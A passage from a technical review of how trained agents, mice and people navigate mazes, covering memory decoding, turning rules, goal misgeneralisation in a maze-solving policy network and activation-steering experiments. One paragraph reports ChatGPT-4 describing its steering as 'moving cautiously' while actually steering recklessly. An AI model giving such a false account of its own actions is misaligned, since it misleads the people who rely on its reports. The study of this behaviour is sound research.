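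Sending the second agent to a third place would help to show whether it has a map or only a route with the loops cut out. If the first agent had looked into a side room on its way and then left, a map would help the second agent find a goal in that room, but the shortened route would not. The experiments covered only trips between the original start and goal.

### Decoding the map and the detours

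Wijmans and colleagues also tried to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. They trained a decoder, a separate network, to take this memory and mark each cell of a 96 by 96 grid as free or blocked. They scored the decoder only on places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path.

The score is the area that both the decoded and the true plan mark, divided by the area that either plan marks. It averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network. If the two plans mark areas of the same size, about half of the decoded area overlaps the true one for the trained agent, compared with a little over a fifth for the untrained network.

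The decoder often drew walls that the agent had never touched. For instance, when the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder might add a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. The researchers acknowledge that these additions depend on what the decoder has learned about how houses look, as well as on the agent's memory.

It would be hard to determine with any decoder whether the agent's memory holds a map or a record of its path. Everything a blind agent can find out about a new house comes from where it has walked and where it has bumped into something, so a complete record of its positions and actions contains as much information about the house as the best map it could make. A decoder that had learned well how houses are laid out could draw the same plan from either. An untrained network isn't a sufficient control, because its memory may not have retained the path.

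The memory is incomplete, though. The researchers trained further decoders to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the decoders received the memory from a different run. Errors were larger for positions on a detour than on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours, which partly explains why the second agent leaves them out.

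The agent forgets detours, which is evidence against it exploring by something like Trémaux's rules, since those rules rely most on remembering failed passages. However, a Trémaux walker could manage with a single mark at the entrance to each passage, and the decoders weren't designed to find such marks.

Decoders that predicted the agent's future positions did better than chance ten steps ahead. Over longer periods, their error in metres was no better than chance, and they made large errors whenever the agent turned back. This suggests that the agent had not worked out its whole route in advance, because its path should then have been more predictable. We can't tell from these errors whether it plans through the parts of the house it has already explored, since even an agent that did so couldn't foresee dead ends in the unexplored parts.

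### Whether the first agent uses its map

The second agent rarely followed walls. It had the same design, sensors and reward as the first, but started each trip with a memory of the house. Together with the results from agents trained in a single house, this suggests that blind policies learn to follow walls when they have no information about the layout. Wall following would then be a way of exploring, and the same policy could store what it finds.

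But these are separately trained networks, so they don't show that a single policy switches from wall following to more direct routes as it learns the house. One could test for such a switch in the first agent's longer runs by comparing how closely it keeps to the walls in new rooms and in rooms it has already crossed.

The transplant has a similar limitation. The second agent, like a much more powerful probe, was trained specifically to use the stored information. Its success shows that the information is useful to a network with that training, but the first agent, which always started with an empty memory, may use it differently or hardly at all.

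The first agent plausibly does use the information it stores. Its training rewarded only reaching goals efficiently, and a network with random weights doesn't store the same information. Training must therefore have led the agent to store it, most likely because it helped the agent. The agent also performed worse when the researchers limited its memory, which supports the same conclusion.

But the layout could be a by-product. The agent might remember part of its path to decide when to leave a wall, as Bug2 does, and a decoder or a second agent could then reconstruct much of the house from that memory.

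Swapping memories between two runs of the first policy would be a better test. Suppose both runs start at the same place in the same house with the same goal, but the agent finds a closed-off room in only one of them. Later, both runs reach the same spot outside that room, facing the same way. The inputs are now identical, apart perhaps from the previous action, so the researchers could swap the two memories. If the agent uses its map, it should avoid the room when given the memory of finding it closed, and otherwise try it about as often as before. Wijmans and colleagues did not run such an experiment.

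### Agents that can see

The evidence for maps is much weaker in agents with vision. Wijmans and colleagues couldn't usefully repeat the transplant with an agent that had a depth camera, because its routes were already so short that a second agent had little left to improve. They also tried to decode floor plans from its memory. An untrained network did slightly better than the trained one on the same overlap score as before (42.9% against 40.1%), but worse on average accuracy on free and blocked cells (53.1% against 61.8%).

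They call this inconclusive. A sighted agent might store something sparser than a floor plan, such as which rooms connect, and rely on its camera for the details. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. If so, we can learn little from the blind agents about how sighted maze agents work, because an agent that can see openings has less need for a map.

Nobody seems to have repeated the blind-agent experiments independently, but several groups have followed them up with sighted agents. In *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024) argue that a sighted agent doesn't need to store a map. They turn the transplant into a training method by passing a sighted agent's memory to a blind second agent and using the second agent's performance to improve what the first one stores. This method directly rewards storing information that a blind navigator can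 use, so the resulting memories can't show whether ordinary training produces maps.

Several of the same researchers later studied robots with vision. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) report evidence that the agent makes somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon, and that its value function, which estimates future reward, relates to long-term planning. Neither finding by itself shows whether the agent keeps a map of places it can no longer see.

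The blind agents also received their exact position, which may have made mapping easier. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water in an arena of 96 by 96 tiles. These agents saw a window of 9 by 11 tiles and didn't receive their coordinates. They explored in widening loops and then returned to food patches they had found, often by direct routes. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse.

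The agents did well in large arenas only if the researchers also trained them to predict their own position, which wasn't necessary in small arenas. The agents also sometimes returned to their starting point, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest may have helped them reorient without a map. The researchers don't think their agents use structured maps yet, although returning to a remembered place can look like map use.

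*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* comes closest to the missing intervention. Its agent sees only 3 by 3 tiles of a 10 by 10 maze and returns to the start with its memory intact whenever it reaches the goal. Over repeated trips its routes get shorter, unlike a wall follower's.

The researchers identified the directions in the agent's memory that most closely matched the shapes of its paths. When they disturbed these directions, the agent's routes became twice as long and its success rate halved. Unlike the transplant, this experiment tests the policy that built the memory. But, as with any ablation, general damage could explain both changes. The result would be more specific if altering the memory sent the agent down a wrong passage that the researchers had predicted.

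## Mice, people and agents in the same labyrinth

Researchers can't copy one animal's memory into another, so they have to learn what they can from the choices animals make in mazes. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues recorded about 15,000 choices per mouse in a single night and fitted turning rules to them. Other researchers have since put people, a trained network and a language model into a virtual copy of the same labyrinth.

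### The labyrinth

The labyrinth is a perfect maze about 60 centimetres square. A corridor leads from the entrance to a T-junction in the centre. Each arm leads to another T-junction, and so on through six levels, for a total of 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end has a port that gives a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. Each mouse had seven hours in the dark and could return to its cage at any time. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink only at the port, while nine others had water in the cage.

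All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds of maze time. The direct route from the central junction requires six correct choices, each among three options (two ways on and the way back), or 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits. Wrong turns on the way to the port fell to about a third of their initial number over roughly the first ten rewards. Late in the night, about three-quarters of trips to the port had no wrong turns.

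Mice can leave scent, which they could use the way a Trémaux walker uses marks. To test this, the researchers rotated the maze, or only its floor, by 180 degrees for four experienced mice and kept the water port where it was. Three of the mice reached the port without first visiting the place where a scent trail would now have led. Experienced mice therefore don't need scent marks to find the water, though they may have used some in their first hour.

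### Four turning rules

Even the thirsty mice spent 84% of their maze time exploring, which Rosenberg and colleagues define as everything except direct runs to the port or the exit. For these stretches they counted how the mice left each T-junction, depending on how they had come in. The stem of each T leads back towards the entrance and the two arms lead deeper. Four probabilities sum up the counts. The left-hand follower's column here follows from the rule, and the last column is for the thirsty mice:

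| Choice at a T-junction | Random turner | Left-hand follower | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving by the stem, goes on instead of turning back | 0.67 | 1 | 0.77 |
| If so, turns the opposite way to its last turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Arriving by an arm, goes on instead of turning back | 0.67 | 1 | 0.82 |
| If so, takes the stem and not the other arm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The wall follower's two values of 0.5 are averages over left and right. On its way in, it always turns left, which is the opposite of its last turn only if that turn was to the right. On its way out, it takes the stem if it comes from the right arm and goes straight across if it comes from the left.

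A perfect left-hand follower, a perfect right-hand follower and a walker that never turns back at a junction but otherwise picks at random all have the same four values, so those values can't be used to detect a hand rule. Anyone who fitted this model to the agents of Parker-Holder and colleagues would also have to count left and right turns separately to tell a hand rule from random turning.

The numbers do rule out wall following in the mice, however. A wall follower turns back only at dead ends, while the mice turned back at about one junction in five. Random mistakes by a wall follower could produce those extra turns, but would leave the second and fourth values at exactly one half, as would a mixture of mice following the left wall and mice following the right. The mice's values differed from one half because they tended to alternate left and right on the way in, and to leave a branch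 instead of crossing into its neighbour. All 19 mice had nearly the same four values, whether thirsty or not.

These rules need only a memory of the last move. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much of the exploration the rules explain. They counted how many dead ends a mouse visited before it had seen 32 different ones, and defined its efficiency as 32 divided by that number. The mice averaged 0.39. A simulated walker with a mouse's four probabilities reached about 87% of the mouse's efficiency, and one that turned at random reached about 60%.

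A left-hand follower would score a perfect 1, because it visits all 64 dead ends once before repeating any. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the optimal explorer as having perfect memory and complete knowledge of the maze, but a wall follower needs neither to do equally well in a maze without loops. Judged only on how quickly they covered the maze, the mice would have done about two and a half times better by following a wall.

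The four rules are much worse at predicting single choices. With three options, guessing at random leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty per choice. The best model, which uses the mouse's location and its last few moves, leaves 1.24 bits, and the four rules leave about 18% more, or roughly 1.46 bits. The typical probability assigned to the mouse's actual choice is therefore 0.33 for guessing, 0.36 for the four rules and 0.42 for the best model. So a model can reproduce most of an animal's efficiency while predicting its next turn only slightly better than guessing.

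Later models of the same data allow the mouse's aims to change along the way. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) describes the mice as switching between seeking water, going home and exploring, close to the three categories Rosenberg and colleagues defined by hand. Models of this kind can also be fitted to trained agents. For instance, *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) reduces the paths of both mice and agents in this labyrinth to sequences of junctions and dead ends, so that the same predictive model can learn from either.

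### Sudden improvement without a map

At least five of the ten thirsty mice seemed to have a moment of insight. One of them began collecting water five times as often after 1,380 seconds. At 2,070 seconds, it also began making long direct runs to the port from distant parts of the maze five times as often. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the mouse's internal model of the maze had abruptly changed.

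A learner with no map can show the same jump. *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning* (Reddy, 2022) simulates such a learner, which stores only a value for each move at each junction. Its initial preferences come from the mice that got no water in the maze. After each move, the learner shifts that move's value a little towards the value it expects at the next junction, or towards the reward if it has reached it.

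The values therefore build up backwards from the port, one junction at a time. The probability of a direct run is the product of the probabilities of choosing correctly at each junction, so it stays low until learning reaches the starting point, then rises steeply. In a simulated open grid, which has many routes to the goal, the improvement was smooth.

Reddy's explanation also predicts that longer direct runs will begin to increase sharply later than shorter ones, whereas a single insight into the whole layout should improve them all at once. The mouse data show this delay. The simulation simplified the task by ending each run at the water. With the real 90-second wait, the learner often shuttled back and forth at the port. Still, the result means that a sudden improvement in a trained agent is poor evidence that it has a map of the maze.

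The mice's first trips home don't rule out wall following, although their turning probabilities do. Most of these trips began at a dead end and went straight to the exit through six junctions, usually along different corridors from the way in. A left-hand wall follower does the same on its first circuit, because it goes in along the leftmost corridors and comes out along the rightmost ones.

### People, a Q-network and a language model

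According to Caltech's *Mice can learn much faster than previously thought*, graduate students in a simulated version of the maze did about as well as the mice. Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, made a fuller comparison with 17 people recruited online. They moved through a virtual copy of the maze in first-person view, seeing only one and a half tiles ahead. They earned money for collecting rewards alternately at the port and at home, but the researchers didn't tell them how the rewards worked.

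In an hour in the maze, people collected 16.4 rewards on average and mice 18.6. The people varied much more, with a spread of 10.0 against 5.4. Five of the 17 people improved suddenly, as some mice did. Guimarães and colleagues count three such mice out of ten, while the original study counted at least five, so the number depends on how one defines a sudden improvement. Once people knew the way to the reward, they mostly stopped exploring, while the mice kept exploring.

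Some people followed the wall, and one was still doing so late in the session, but none of the mice did. In questionnaires afterwards, the wall followers explained that they already knew the rule as a way of solving mazes. It slowed them down, because someone who never lets go of the wall makes a full circuit of the maze for every visit to the port. Counting each move from one junction or dead end to the next as a step, the circuit takes 252 steps, while the direct route there and back takes 12. Many of the extra steps are short, because the corridors shrink towards the dead ends, but a wall follower never gets faster with practice.

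The two artificial agents were a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from reward to estimate how good each action is, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a language model now long out of date. At first, the agents received only whether there was a wall, a reward or nothing directly in front of them, behind them, to their left and to their right. They could step forwards or backwards, or make a quarter-turn. Neither agent collected any rewards with this information.

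Guimarães and colleagues describe these as the same conditions that mice and people faced, but a mouse can also remember its own movements. They mention no memory in the DQN. Without memory, it couldn't have followed the left-hand rule, because it would have the same problem at these T-junctions as a memoryless wall follower has at a crossroads. An agent that has just turned left out of the stem has the same surroundings as one that has just arrived from the right arm.

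The language model, o1-mini, received its full history, so it had the memory for wall following. Its input grew so long that each run had to stop at 600 steps, which took about seven hours and cost $15. A full circuit takes at least 252 forward steps and 254 quarter-turns, so each run had time for about one circuit at most. A flawless wall follower would probably still have reached the port once, so o1-mini presumably wasn't following walls flawlessly.

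The researchers then added the agent's coordinates and heading to the input. The DQN learned the optimal path in 100,000 steps, about a minute of computing, and o1-mini collected a few rewards. The DQN's success is weak evidence of how it navigates, because the maze never changed and the DQN could learn the right move for each place, like the agents that Dhiman and colleagues tested on a fixed map.

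### Why an agent might follow walls

The people in the virtual labyrinth followed walls because they knew the rule, while the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues seem to have done so because they didn't know the layout of the house. Mice hug walls in the open for a different reason. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) found this in *Of Mice and Machines*, using an arena with scattered obstacles where a robot chased the mice and blew air at them.

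About 70% of the mice's paths there stayed near a wall for most of their length. In a simulated version, a trained agent reached the goal almost as often as the mice (80% against 86%), but none of its paths kept to the walls. When Han and colleagues made bad experiences count 200 times as much in training, the agent kept to the walls more. So a heavy penalty for danger can also produce wall following, without any rule about junctions.

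A single route along a wall looks the same whether it comes from prior knowledge, a cautious reflex or missing information. Giving the agent the missing information would help to distinguish these causes. The blind agents trained in a single house didn't follow walls, while Han and colleagues' mice kept to them even after mastering the task. But a person who trusts the rule may also follow it for the whole session, so persistence isn't enough to tell knowledge from reflex. Removing the robot might help to tell them apart, since a cautious animal should relax once it has learned that the arena is safe.

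Guimarães and colleagues used an easier method and asked people to explain their routes. Relying on such explanations is riskier with a language model. Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT-4 steer the simulated mouse, and it wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal" while steering recklessly into the arena. People's explanations can be wrong too, but the ones Guimarães and colleagues collected at least matched the routes people took.

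### Planning in foraging agents

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue for studying trained agents as one would study animals, using the recurrent agents that search a large arena for food and water. In one analysis, they went back 50 steps from each meal and used a statistical model to examine which of the food patches it already knew the agent chose to return to. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met more predators.

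These preferences are evidence of memory rather than random wandering, because an agent without a record of earlier visits couldn't choose this way. But a habit such as "go back to the last good patch" would produce similar preferences, so we can't tell from them whether the agent is planning.

To test for planning, the researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's future position from its memory, and these beat chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. Chance here means an error as large as the distance the agent typically moves in that time, so beating it requires some information about the direction of travel. But an agent can be predictable without having planned anything. If it tends to keep going straight, or to turn back towards the middle when it nears the edge, then much of its future position can be predicted from its current position and recent movement. A stricter baseline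 would use only those two inputs, and only accuracy beyond that baseline would suggest a plan.

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues left out the agents' extra training in predicting their own position, the decoders did no better than chance, but there was little effect on how the agents moved. Either those agents planned in a form that a linear decoder can't detect, or most of the movement that looks like planning doesn't depend on the decoded information.

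In an account from April 2026, Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning, since an agent walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment, or following a simple heuristic. They regard the decoding as a strong sign of planning. A more convincing test would be to intervene by changing the part of the memory that predicts the agent's position 50 steps ahead, leaving its record of its current position untouched, and seeing whether the agent sets off for the new place.

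## A network that sees the whole maze from above

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines in detail a network that steers a mouse to a piece of cheese. The network receives a picture of the whole maze, so unlike agents that see only the nearest tiles, it could work out a route without exploring first.

### The mouse and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network while studying goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, so each number it produces depends only on a small patch of that input.

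The network takes a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture of the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and calculates a probability for each of five actions: a step up, down, left or right, or no move.

The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 perfect mazes, which ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 tiles. The mouse always started in the bottom-left corner, and the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 tiles. Reaching the cheese ended the run and earned the only reward. That region covers all of the smallest mazes but only 4% of the tiles in the largest. In a large maze, a policy that went to the top-right corner would therefore always have ended up near the cheese.

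By the end of training, the mouse reliably reached the cheese. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes still went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In certain mazes, it reached neither.

### What readers guessed

Before the results came out in March 2023, TurnTrout, who led the team, invited guesses about the network's algorithm and gave "follows the right-hand rule" as an example.

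None of the readers who discussed that rule expected the network to use it. The reader who had noted that the rule would work in these mazes thought the network should at least have learned to skip shallow dead ends. Another expected short paths and "no right-hand-wall shenanigans". A third thought the network wouldn't follow the rule because it could see the whole maze.

The readers suggested several other algorithms:

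- Signals spread outwards from the cheese and the mouse through the open corridors, alongside a simpler habit of going to the top-right corner first.
- The network divides the maze into patches, works out which openings on the edge of each patch connect, and merges the patches into larger ones.
- Some filters push the mouse away from the bottom-left corner, others pull it towards the top-right, and others make it less likely to walk into a wall.
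- The network works backwards from the cheese.

One reader expected the mouse to take the shortest path to the cheese in small mazes, but to go to the top-right region first in large ones and look for the cheese from there.

TurnTrout also asked how likely the network was to have a single objective that it planned over. Most of those who gave a number said 10% or less, though one said 80%.

### Why the network can't follow a wall

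The third reader's conclusion was right because the network has no memory. Unless the picture shows the mouse's heading, the network can't distinguish a mouse entering a dead end from one leaving it, which it would need to do to follow a wall. Seeing the whole maze doesn't stop a policy from following one.

Many two-dimensional games flip a character's image to face left or right as it moves. If this game does so, the image shows the mouse's last sideways move, which distinguishes entering from leaving in a horizontal corridor. But a mouse that goes up a vertical dead end and comes back down makes no sideways move, so the picture is the same on the way in and out. An image that turned to face all four directions would solve this. However, with 25 tiles across 64 pixels, the mouse is less than three pixels wide, which leaves hardly any room to show a direction.

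The same argument excludes Trémaux's rules, the Pledge algorithm and the bug rules, because they also send the walker into dead ends and back out.

The network also probably doesn't just head for the top-right corner and avoid bumping into walls. Suppose an agent with that policy enters a dead end 5 moves deep that leads up and to the right. If it moves inwards with probability 0.9 at every tile except the last, each time it turns round at the end it has about a 1 in 7,400 chance of getting out before returning to the end. Even if it got out, it would probably go straight back in.

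A mouse with this policy would get stuck in many mazes, but the real mouse reliably reached the cheese in training. The network must therefore recognise most deep dead ends before the mouse enters them. It needs some information about how distant corridors connect, which it could get from search, dead-end filling or learned patterns.

### Where the mouse goes

The mouse's path shows its destination but little about how the network found the way. The researchers mainly studied what makes the mouse choose the cheese over the corner as its destination.

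They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept only mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate, and dropped those with the cheese in the region where it appeared during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

The researchers then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They settled on three features and also tried leaving out each one:

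| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner | 75.9% |
| Without the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

With all three features, each distance has a negative weight, so the mouse is less likely to reach cheese that is far away by any of these measures. Predictions from the features make a little over a third fewer errors than the constant prediction.

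The straight-line distance from the decision square is the useful one for identifying a rule. A policy that compared only the lengths of the routes to its two destinations would ignore it, since the mouse can't walk through walls. The researchers concluded that the mouse is more attracted to the cheese when it is visually close, even after they accounted for walking distance.

This evidence is fairly weak. Leaving the feature out lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. The straight-line and walking distances are also highly correlated (0.886). The regression assumes that the effect of walking distance is a simple weighted term. If it isn't, the straight-line distance could pick up some of the effect that the regression misses.

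The paper's figures for this feature are also inconsistent. Its weight is −0.516 in the regression on three features but +0.523 in the regression on six, although the text says its sign never changed. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, because an earlier regression in the blog-post version of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* gave −0.623.

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks, each with a cheese region of a different size, and the researchers repeated the regression for 13 of them. The weight on straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The other two features had negative weights in all 13. So even if the effect is real in the main network, training doesn't reliably produce it.

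The distance from the cheese to the corner is much stronger evidence that straight-line distance matters. On its own, the straight-line distance predicts the outcome 77.3% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the walking distance. The mouse seems to respond to where the cheese appears in the picture, and to be drawn to it more when the cheese is near the part of the maze where it always was in training. That explains which destination the mouse chooses, but the network could still find the route to either one by an ordinary shortest-path search.

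The effect of walking distance is hard to interpret because the network picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so a longer walk gives the mouse more chances to go astray. TurnTrout raised this possibility when asking for predictions, and one reader gave it a 40% chance of explaining the whole effect.

One pair of mazes avoids this problem. Both mazes have the same two straight-line distances, but the walk from the decision square to the cheese is much longer in one. In that maze, the network's action probabilities make the mouse far less likely to go for the cheese. Random slips along the way can't explain the difference, because the comparison uses the probabilities themselves. The difference suggests that the network has some measure of the route through the corridors, although a single pair of mazes is limited evidence.

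### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the picture of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose activity moved with it. Channel 55, for example, has positive values around the cheese and mostly negative values elsewhere.

To test whether the network uses these 11 channels to locate the cheese, the researchers copied the channels' activity from a run on another maze into the run on the original maze. They did this in 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

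Even a perfect result wouldn't be 100% and 0%, because the action should stay the same when the new cheese location lies along the same branch as the old one or is too far away to attract the mouse. A more informative measure would be how often the swap produced the action expected for the new location. In the paper's examples, the mouse went to the new location if it was near the top-right corner and otherwise ignored it, as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner. But the paper doesn't count such cases.

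The 11% suggests that the channels carry other information besides the location of the cheese. A second measurement makes this clearer. The researchers averaged the change in the action probabilities over every free tile in 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

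Most of the change happens even when the cheese is in the same place. The averages include many tiles where the cheese hardly matters, which makes its effect look smaller than it is at the decision square. The researchers found these results weaker than they had expected, and suggested that they might have picked channels that strongly affect actions in general. Another possibility is that the channels also contain information about nearby walls, which the network would need to find a route.

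### Moving the target

The researchers could also redirect the mouse without copying anything from another maze. They set a single number in channel 55 to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers at that layer unchanged. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that number's position.

TurnTrout had asked readers how likely it was that editing at most 0.01% of the network's activations, or about three numbers at this layer, could steer the mouse to a range of places in at least three-quarters of mazes. Their answers ranged from 1% to 40%. Editing one number had more effect than most respondents expected, but it doesn't work everywhere, so it's unclear whether it meets that standard.

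To measure how well the edit works, the researchers removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each free tile in turn. If the direct route to a tile takes t steps, and the network gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ to the correct actions along it, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

The score is the average probability of the correct action, calculated so that long routes don't score lower just because they are long. In mazes of 13 by 13 tiles, it averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

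These averages are hard to turn into a success rate. If the mouse had a 0.647 probability of acting correctly at every step, it would complete a 10-step route without a wrong action only 1.3% of the time. But this counts standing still as a wrong action, although it does no harm, and the scores differ greatly between tiles. The mouse is easy to steer to tiles near its usual route to the top-right corner and much harder to steer to tiles far from that route, although the edit makes the mouse more likely to reach those tiles too.

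Putting real cheese on a tile worked better than any of the edits. The network may have other ways of locating the cheese besides these 11 channels, or the edits may poorly imitate the activity that real cheese produces.

The edits also provide evidence against wall following. If the network followed walls, moving the target would not change the mouse's turns. But when the edits move the target and leave the walls the same, the mouse often makes the turns that lead to the new location. Later layers must be combining the target with information about the maze.

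This is close to the test that NicholasKees and janus proposed for search, in which changing only the target should redirect the whole process. The network partly passes, but it does best with targets near the route it usually takes, whereas a general search should work equally well for every target in the maze.

A simpler rule, such as taking whichever open branch points towards the target, could also pass in many mazes. One could distinguish this rule from search by scoring only targets whose route first leads away from them, as in the bent T-maze. The published averages combine these targets with the easy ones.

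### Removing the cheese and strengthening the corner

Another set of experiments changed the activity of all 128 channels at once. The researchers placed the mouse at the start of a maze, ran the network with and without cheese in the maze, and took the difference between the two sets of activity. They then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the network's activity at every step of a run with the cheese present.

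In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as if the researchers had removed the cheese from the picture. The vector also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two tiles of the original position. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so general damage doesn't explain why it ignored the cheese.

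The researchers made a second vector, for the top-right corner, by changing a maze so that the mouse could get further up and to the right, then taking the difference in the network's activity between the two versions. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. When they also subtracted the cheese vector, both effects appeared.

However, adding the cheese vector didn't attract the mouse to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't keep it away from the corner. If each vector simply set how strongly a destination attracts the mouse, either adding or subtracting it should change where the mouse goes. The cheese vector seems to hide or reveal the cheese at one place in the picture. Adding it would then do nothing, because the network can already detect the cheese there.

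One reader questioned whether channel 55 was part of the mouse's "motivation", since it might only encode where the cheese is. A team member answered that the motivation is just the part of the network that draws the mouse towards a target, and that a channel marking the target belongs to it. The reader's description is enough for the question of which rule the network uses. The channel supplies a location, and other parts of the network have to turn it into a move.

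### From a target to a turn

The researchers said in their post that they didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses the cheese-tracking channels. Their experiments show a good deal about where the mouse is heading but much less about how the network finds the way there.

Some channels in the last convolutional layer come closer to representing the route. A researcher who later studied the same network compared two mazes that differed by one wall tile. That tile determined whether the route to the cheese went up or right. The total activity of channel 121 was high when the route went up and low when it went right. Channel 73 was linked to moves to the right in the same way, and other channels seemed to represent left and down.

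When the cheese was in its training region, a high total in channel 121 meant that the way to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was high, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time but usually didn't find the cheese. The results for channel 73 suggest why. When that channel's total was high at a decision square and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes. Right was the way to the corner in 65% and the way to the cheese in 33%.

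The channel also influences the mouse's moves. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is often a mistake, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time. Setting channel 121 to zero raised this to 52%. The improvement is stronger evidence of this influence than a decline would have been, because random damage rarely makes a network better at its task.

These channels have high values only around the mouse. They seem to hold its next move rather than the whole route, so the network has already chosen the turn by this point. Setting 16 important channels to zero at once changed many action probabilities in one maze but not where the mouse ended up, so the network must store the choice in other channels too.

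The researchers found the cheese-tracking channels after the network's first 8 convolutional layers, with 7 more still to come. The network must combine the cheese's location with the layout of the corridors somewhere in those last 7 layers, although the earlier layers may already have computed which corridors connect.

This leaves too few layers for the classical methods in their simplest form. In a maze of 25 by 25 tiles, the route from the bottom-left corner to the top-right takes at least 48 steps. A breadth-first search that advanced one tile per layer would cover only 15. Dead-end filling at the same speed would close off only the last 15 tiles of a long blind corridor. The network must either cover several tiles per layer or rely on patterns that usually indicate the correct turn.

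The guess about merging patches fits this design well. The network repeatedly halves its grid resolution, from 64 by 64 pixels to 8 by 8 cells, each about 3 tiles wide. A layer working on these cells can pass information across several tiles in one step. But the reader who proposed the method couldn't see how the network would record which openings belong together, and the published experiments don't test for such a record.

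That reader's test, which moves the cheese between the ends of two long branches, would help here. If the mouse chose the correct branch in many such mazes, the network would have to be following connections between corridors over a long distance.

Another reader suggested building corridors with many misleading connections to lure the mouse the wrong way. Such mazes could also help distinguish a classical method from a learned shortcut. Adding side branches to a dead end doesn't change the route to the cheese, so a network that searches or fills dead ends correctly should still make the same turn. A network that favors open-looking branches might send the mouse into the dead end.

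## A network that finds paths by filling dead ends

The next network, which is not an agent, takes an image of a maze and produces a second image showing the route. It learned to do this from solved examples rather than from rewards. This report includes it because researchers have compared it with a classical rule, dead-end filling, more closely than anyone has compared a trained agent with the left-hand rule.

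*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced the network. Knutson and colleagues, who later tested it, call it DT-Net.

### A block of layers that repeats

The task comes from Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*. They generated perfect mazes, marked the start and the goal in green and red, and found each route with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The network must label every pixel as on or off the route, and a single wrong pixel makes the whole answer wrong.

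DT-Net trained only on mazes of 9 by 9 tiles, not counting the border. Such a maze has 25 cells joined by 24 one-tile passages.

One layer converts the picture into 128 channels. A block of layers processes these channels, then repeatedly processes its own output. Three final layers turn the result into a route. Because the block uses the same weights every time, it can run any number of times without retraining.

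Large mazes need more repetitions because information can travel only a limited distance in each one. The block has five layers. If each layer passes information to the next pixel, and a tile is two pixels wide, a signal moves at most two and a half tiles per repetition. The longest possible route in a 9 by 9 maze has 48 steps, which takes about 20 repetitions, and training used up to 30. In a 99 by 99 maze, the longest possible route has 4,998 steps, which takes about 2,000 repetitions. The network that steers a mouse to cheese has 15 layers and can't add more for a bigger maze.

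*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) had already tested whether networks trained on small mazes could solve larger ones by running for longer. According to Bansal and colleagues, those earlier networks got from 9 by 9 mazes to 13 by 13, but their answers fell apart if they ran for too long. DT-Net has two changes to prevent this:

- The block receives the original picture again at every repetition, so it can't lose track of the maze.
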